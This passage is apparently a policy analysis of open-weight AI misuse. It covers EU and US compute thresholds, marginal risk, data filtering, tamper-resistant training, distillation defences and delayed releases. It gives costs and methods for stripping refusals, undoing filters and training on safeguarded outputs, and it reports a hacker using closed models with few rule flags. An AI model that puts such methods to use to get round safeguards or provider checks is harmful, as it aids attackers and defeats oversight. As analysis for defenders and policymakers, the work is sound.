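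Removing safeguards falls even further below the compute threshold. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 chip-hours. If the chips were H100s, that is about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 1/680 of the estimated threshold for GLM-5. Making a model stop refusing dangerous requests may well change its systemic risk significantly, which is the test the Commission says it cares about, but the change would not meet the computing criterion. A criminal who alters a model and keeps it private also has not put it on the market.

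### American laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning they add. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. At the rates used above, 10²⁶ operations cost about $208 million, far more than any of the three small-actor budgets.

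New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, which do not refer to human data. Both laws target companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars, on the assumption that these companies will produce the most dangerous models. Neither law covers a small actor who retrains a downloaded model, whatever its labels cost.

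The federal position is less clear. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government has in practice been licensing models, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it takes later modification into account or what it assumes about data.

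### Meta and Google

Companies' own frameworks give more detail on what an attacker would need. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and works back to the steps that would lead to them. Its most serious risk level applies to a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out those steps. Meta says it may consider how much money an attacker has, along with other obstacles such as access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Human labels are not among these examples, but the list is open-ended, so their absence does not show what Meta assumes about them.

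The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the criterion is whether a model gives meaningful help to actors with low to moderate resources. "Resources" covers money and skill in general and does not single out data. Protecting a model's weights from theft is central to the framework but has no use once the developer has published them.

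Neither framework requires evaluators to assume that an attacker must hire experts to grade thousands of answers. But evaluators who do assume this may underestimate how much an attacker could improve the model with AI feedback.

### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI relied on a two-week delay. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, the company claims its models had already found more than 2,400 of them, including over 1,000 it rated high or critical.

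*GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, reports that Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. It also says that the promised date had passed by then, but the two dates are exactly 14 days apart, so Z.AI seems to have kept to its schedule.

A delay of this kind works however an attacker later trains the model, so cheap labels don't weaken it. If a software maker fixes a flaw before the weights are released, and its customers install the fix, no retrained copy can use that flaw against them. But the delay lasted only two weeks, which added roughly a tenth to the four to seven months by which AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

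Sources disagree about GLM-5.3's licence. The DeepLearning.AI article, published before the weights were released, says the licence had not yet been announced and notes that GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the material. GLM-5.3 Flash also has the MIT licence, according to its Hugging Face page. The full GLM-5.3 has a separate licence, which KIberblick describes as close to MIT with one added condition. Sources that describe GLM-5.3 as MIT-licensed probably confuse it with GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 Flash.

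The condition applies to companies that sell access to the model or a fine-tuning service. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. Li Zixuan of Z.AI described the same limit in ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), and confirmed that others may fine-tune the model and use it commercially. The licence therefore restricts only the largest cloud companies and leaves small actors free to retrain the model. It would also be unlikely to stop someone planning a crime.

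The clause could affect Z.AI's own obligations in Europe. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission denies this exemption to models whose licences restrict use above a certain number of users, but it allows proportionate restrictions for safety. Z.AI's clause resembles both kinds of restriction, because it depends on a company's size and requires a security review.

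KIberblick considers hardware the real barrier. Even the most heavily compressed version it lists needs 217 gigabytes, and compression clearly reduces its quality. It argues that anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. This argument is fair on price but weaker on safety because, as the article notes, no provider can block someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

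### The case for regulating developers by marginal risk

Defenders of these policies can reply that the policies do not need to mention human data. The developer is the last party that can decide whether to publish the weights, and regulators can find, question and fine a developer but not everyone who downloads its model. If the rule requires the developer to consider what others could do with its model by any route, cheaper labels make that assessment harder but do not make the rule obsolete.

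The EU's reasoning fits this view. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider of a systemic-risk model "cannot reasonably foresee" how those changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which would include cheap fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the developer's tests. Few developers have published tests as thorough as OpenAI's, and even OpenAI postponed its cost estimates for low-resource attackers.

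The second part of the defence is marginal risk, the difference a release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

If people can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking one more model loses its benefits and prevents little harm. The US government adopted this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and technology. NTIA had to examine powerful models with public weights. President Biden's order of October 2023 had defined these to include models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, so ease of modification was part of NTIA's task from the start.

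NTIA assessed the risks that open weights add to those of AI in general and concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act. FedScoop reports that the possible actions included restrictions on access. NTIA mentions human feedback when discussing which parts of a model's development a company can open or keep closed, but does not present it there as a barrier to attackers.

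NTIA acknowledged the limits of its method. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA's report was advisory, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

### A series of small steps

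A model's marginal risk depends on what is already available, and that changes quickly. OpenAI at first compared its biology-trained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and gpt-oss generally did better. Before the work was finished, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with its own trained model. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

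The choice of comparison matters as much as the timing. On Z.AI's figures for ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points more than Kimi K3, the best earlier open-weight model in its table, which is a large step for open models. The closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored another 22 points higher, so GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with all models. But comparing open models with closed ones leaves out OpenAI's ability to cut off a customer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used the comparison with open models when he warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells the closed alternative, though its own paper on gpt-oss had also given particular weight to what a release adds.

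Even a fixed method can fail over a series of releases. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous level, the best open-weight model scores 40, and a developer may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best one available. After n releases, the best score can be

40 + 3n.

The sixth release can reach 58 and the seventh 61. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but together the increases pass the dangerous level. OpenAI warns of this in its paper and recommends that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. In the example, a second rule against publishing anything above 60 would stop the seventh release.

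California's law avoids part of the problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's. But the exception covers only information, and much of the concern about GLM-5.3 involves work the model carries out.

The EU's rule has a similar gap for modifications. Suppose three developers improve an open-weight model in turn, each using 30% as much computing as the original training. Together they add 90%, but none crosses the one-third threshold. If each treats the version it downloaded as the original, the threshold rises with every step. The Commission counts the computing behind inherited weights toward a model's total, so the final version could pass 10²⁵ operations and be presumed to pose systemic risk, but under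 the one-third test none of the three developers would be its provider.

Cheap feedback makes a chain like this more likely, because more people can afford a step. Most of them would have no duty to assess either kind of risk when they published a modified derivative. The original developer's assessment might cover the first step, but it would probably not cover the third, which starts from a model that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

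## Which protections still work when labels cost almost nothing?

An AI judge can grade a model's attempts, but it cannot supply facts that neither it nor the model has learned. Keeping dangerous material out of training therefore still makes a model harder to misuse, even for someone who needs no human labelers. So far, the added cost to attackers has been modest. In small models, an attacker who has the right text can restore the missing knowledge with less than $100 of computing. Training a model to resist later changes has been a weaker protection. Several protections outside the model also still work when labels are cheap, including delayed releases and better-defended targets.

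### Removing dangerous material before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used the same design and 550 billion training tokens for each, so the models differed only in which data the researchers had removed.

A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords that a language model had compiled. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped this check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

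The evaluation used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the evaluation also included versions that were harder to guess. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

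The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. Filtering therefore also protects against developers who weaken a model by accident.

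A self-improvement loop gives such a model few correct answers to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly in 20% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so it can learn from most groups. If filtering cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The model learns nothing from the other groups because every attempt fails. Even when an attempt succeeds, a judge model with the same gap in its knowledge could not recognize the correct answer.

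Training directly on the missing text avoids this problem and requires no labels. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run on O'Brien's model would cost about $50, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. Although the paper treats 10,000 steps as the most training needed to restore the lost knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount their filter withstood, the computing is cheap on either reading.

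O'Brien and colleagues expect the text an attacker needs to become the bottleneck. The datasets and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, even though that material was fairly harmless. They think a good collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. That would stop an individual with $1,000 but not a group with $1 million. But nobody has measured how good the text needs to be, and a model that already has the knowledge might be able to write it. Filtering one model also helps less when people can download an unfiltered one that is just as capable.

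Filtering also does not stop a model from using documents the user supplies. On a test of 1,000 biology questions, the filtered models did well when given the relevant passage with each question. But someone who can find the passage can read it without the model, so the model may add little.

### Why the results differ

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose data had not been cut in the same way. The two models were about equally good at general science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cut had worked. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, it found no substantial difference in biology.

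Removing a random half of a dataset is a much weaker protection than trying to remove every relevant document. A fact that appears in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500, which may be enough for a model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. They also compared models that were otherwise alike, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in ways that hide an effect.

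Because extra biology text did little for o4-mini, OpenAI thinks an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding such text to gpt-oss. But OpenAI did not try this in its worst-case test, and it concedes that putting the filtered documents back might make the model more capable.

Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives these results from the company's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

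| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reduced the new training's gain in K3's score by only about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7.

One likely reason is that Moonshot made the cuts late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so leaving material out of the new training could not erase what K3 had already learned. Moonshot also wanted to keep the model good at programming. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the reinforcement learning environments as well as the text. But a model that gets better at finding and fixing faults in code will probably get better at exploiting them too. K3's refusals were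 no substitute for removing the skill. When British and American government testers examined K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Across such results, Casper and colleagues observe that filtering seems to work when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether filtering can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending computers.

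Even removing a whole field from the training data may not help for long if that data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks instead of words, and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at others. Training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, this cost $47 to $79.

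That price doesn't include the work of finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public. The researchers suggest that protecting such models may also require restricting access to the models or to sensitive data. Their models needed examples from a viral family to do well on that family, and did not readily learn it from examples of other families. Restricting a limited set of data might therefore work, but only if that data is not already widely available.

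### Filtering in larger models

Filtering a dangerous subject out of training data may protect larger models more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When they hid individual medical words, an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's grasp of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computing. When they dropped whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30.

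Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step. They filtered out medical documents, but at regular intervals they used some of them to train the model to predict medical text badly. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion weights, it took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This is a 20-fold improvement, but the attack still needs only

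6 × 1.03 billion weights × 2.09 million tokens = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does that in about half a minute, for less than three cents. The advantage over filtering alone was only threefold in a model with 113 million weights, so it grew quickly with size. If the advantage kept growing, undoing the protection in a model the size of GLM-5.3 could become expensive, but nobody has tested the method near that size.

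Cheap labels help developers find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions, because models can now do much of the sorting. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label some of their classifier's training examples, and experts labeled others.

Sorting on this scale produces mistakes, and a capable model may learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates more errors. The developer steers dangerous knowledge into a specific set of weights during training, then removes those weights. The paper cites earlier evidence that such methods can work even when developers identify only half of the harmful examples. A developer could also use these methods to produce two versions of a model, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

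### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that may already have learned dangerous material. In one method, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy still refuses harmful requests. Another method is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

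In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. Well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions. The researchers' own improved defence lowered the attacks' success rates by only 10% to 20%. The protections also failed in the tamper-resistant models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

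These methods change how a model responds to harmful requests but leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. They fail largely regardless of what labels cost, because the attacks don't need graded answers.

O'Brien and colleagues point out another weakness of methods that only increase the number of training steps an attacker needs. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. They got better results by combining filtering with a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects. The safeguard made it harder for the model to use supplied documents, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination they tried withstood every attack. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it burdensome.

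### Limits on closed models as teachers and judges

A small actor can also give a model knowledge it lacks by training it on a stronger model's answers. Providers of closed models can try to prevent this because they control who uses their models and what answers those users receive. *DistillGuard* (2026) lists several options, such as detecting suspicious requests, limiting how many requests a customer can send, and rewording or withholding parts of the answers.

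Most of these defences have drawbacks. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, can help a provider show afterwards that someone copied its model, but it does not prevent the copying, as *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out. Changing the text itself can make it less natural. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a method that steers the teacher away from words that would help a student learn. This also lowers the teacher's accuracy, though more slowly than the student's. The study counts the defence as practical if the teacher's accuracy stays at or above 70%, which allows a drop of up to 20 percentage points, enough that paying customers would notice.

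Filters that block dangerous answers also leave a gap, because other models can gain dangerous capabilities by training on the answers the filters allow. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on a safeguarded closed model's answers reduced their shortfall in a hazardous area of chemistry by about 40%.

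Such filters may still have slowed Kimi K3's progress in hacking. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general work, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attacks and the copied answers would have contained few examples of them. This explanation is speculative and relies on an unproven allegation. If the filters did slow K3, the effect was short-lived, since K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks as K3 about three months later.

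Providers have even less control over judging. A verdict may be a single word, which leaves little text to alter, and an actor can grade with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on their own machines. Blocking access to closed judges might lower the quality of the feedback but would not make it expensive.

### Tests and delays before release

The original developer can decide not to publish a model, so it needs to know what others could do with the weights. Its worst-case fine-tuning test should include data written and graded by models, as OpenAI's test partly did. A realistic test would now also let an AI agent build the tasks and run some of the training, since a small actor could do the same. This would help estimate how much an attack would cost someone with a budget of $1,000 or $100,000, which OpenAI left for later work.

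A test protects people only if a bad result can change the developer's plans. The best-documented test contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, so we can't tell from it whether a worse result would have prevented the release. A test can also miss stronger attacks. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as only a lower limit on what an attacker might achieve.

Developers can also delay a release and give defenders early access, as Z.AI did for two weeks. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. The share still vulnerable after t months is then

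0.5^t.

Delaying a model's release by half a month leaves about 71% of vulnerable machines unrepaired, while a four-month delay leaves about 6%. These estimates assume regular repairs, but real repairs are less regular and some machines never get them. They also assume that defenders know what to fix, so a delay is worth much more if defenders can use the model during it. Cheap labels do not shorten the delay unless they help a rival publish an equally capable model sooner.

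### Hosting sites and computing providers

Websites that host models can remove modified versions, which mainly hinders people who could not alter a model themselves. Hugging Face has removed some harmful models but left similar ones up.

Removing models could disrupt criminals, as police operations against criminal software have, but anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can upload it again. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, mentions three criminal services that returned within three to six months of a police operation. The security company Proofpoint nevertheless found that such operations slowed criminals down and made them trust one another less.

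Companies that rent out chips could check who their customers are and question unusually large orders. The table shows which jobs might attract attention, based on the costs given so far.

| Job | Chip-hours | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter | about 10 | $50 |
| Restoring the largest protein model | 12–20 | $47–79 |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals | 600–2,200 | $1,200–4,400 |
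| Week-long search by 12 agents on a mid-sized model | about 16,000 | $40,000–48,000 |
| One month of training all of GLM-5.3's weights | at least 63,000 | at least $158,000 |

The first three jobs would look like ordinary work by a student or start-up, so a rule strict enough to catch them would also burden many legitimate customers. Checks on rented chips could do more about the last two jobs, particularly the last, which requires at least 88 linked chips for a month. They would therefore be more useful against people who want to strengthen a large model than against those who only want to remove its refusals. Free labels do not change this, because they do not reduce the number of chips needed for training. But these checks would not cover someone who owns enough hardware.

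### Stronger defences

Better security protects a computer network regardless of how an attacker's model was trained or whether it is open. Uren describes a hacker of questionable skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Criminal hacking looks much like legitimate security testing, so a provider often cannot tell them apart without knowing the customer's intent.

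Governments and companies can improve their own security, and AI developers can help. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to make open-source software safer. In November 2026, as Martin reported, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. The difficulty is getting thousands of organizations to adopt security practices they already know they should follow.

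Biological defenses can't be deployed overnight the way a software update can reach millions of machines. But an attacker still needs materials and equipment, so suppliers can check their customers regardless of which AI model they used. OpenAI also calls for broader investment in society's resilience to biological threats, partly because it expects that even small open models may eventually reach its "High" risk level.

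### The case for openness

One drawback of restrictions is that they hinder research. Kuo and colleagues could find weaknesses in tamper-resistant models because they had the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what filtering changes inside a model.

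Open weights also spread power and competition beyond a few companies. Limits on distillation could hurt a small developer that wants to train a cheap model for an ordinary purpose. Identity checks are also easier for a large company than for a student. Hospitals and other organizations with sensitive records have another reason to want open weights, which is that they can run the models privately.

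Open weights also let a company check its code for flaws locally, which it may prefer to sending private code to an outside provider. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations check their own software, and Uren reports that security researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open models, even ones weaker than the leading closed systems.

Security teams exploit flaws to find out which ones are serious, so removing hacking skill from a model weakens some defenders along with attackers. The 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost came from a test of exploiting flaws. Filtering has a similar drawback in science. A model that knows no medicine would be useless to a clinic, so filtering suits narrow subjects with few legitimate users better than broad ones.

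### Futility and delay

Uren considers it "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models away from bad actors. He wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos on a desktop computer, and to spend less effort on mandatory safeguards and export bans. The evidence on safeguards supports much of this view. A model's refusals can be removed cheaply, nobody can recall published weights, and one developer's decision to hold back does not stop others from releasing models.

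A delay can be useful even if everyone eventually gets the same model. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months. At the repair rate in the earlier example, about 6% of the vulnerable computers would still be unrepaired after four months, and about 1% after seven. Defenders would gain much less from the delay if they did not have the closed models or did not use them to look for flaws. A few months may help less in biology, where new protections take longer to develop.

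Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, saying it did not want to publish weights that would raise the upper limit of that ability. On Moonshot's own test, the version without cuts would have raised the best open-weight score in the comparison from 85.7% to 90.5%, while the released version scored below DeepSeek's model. Attackers can still download DeepSeek's model, so the cuts only keep them from getting a better one until another developer publishes a model that scores higher.

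Governments could make such restraint depend less on each company's choice. InternetUA reports that in October China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restricting exports of tools that automatically find software flaws. Such controls might slow the next release.
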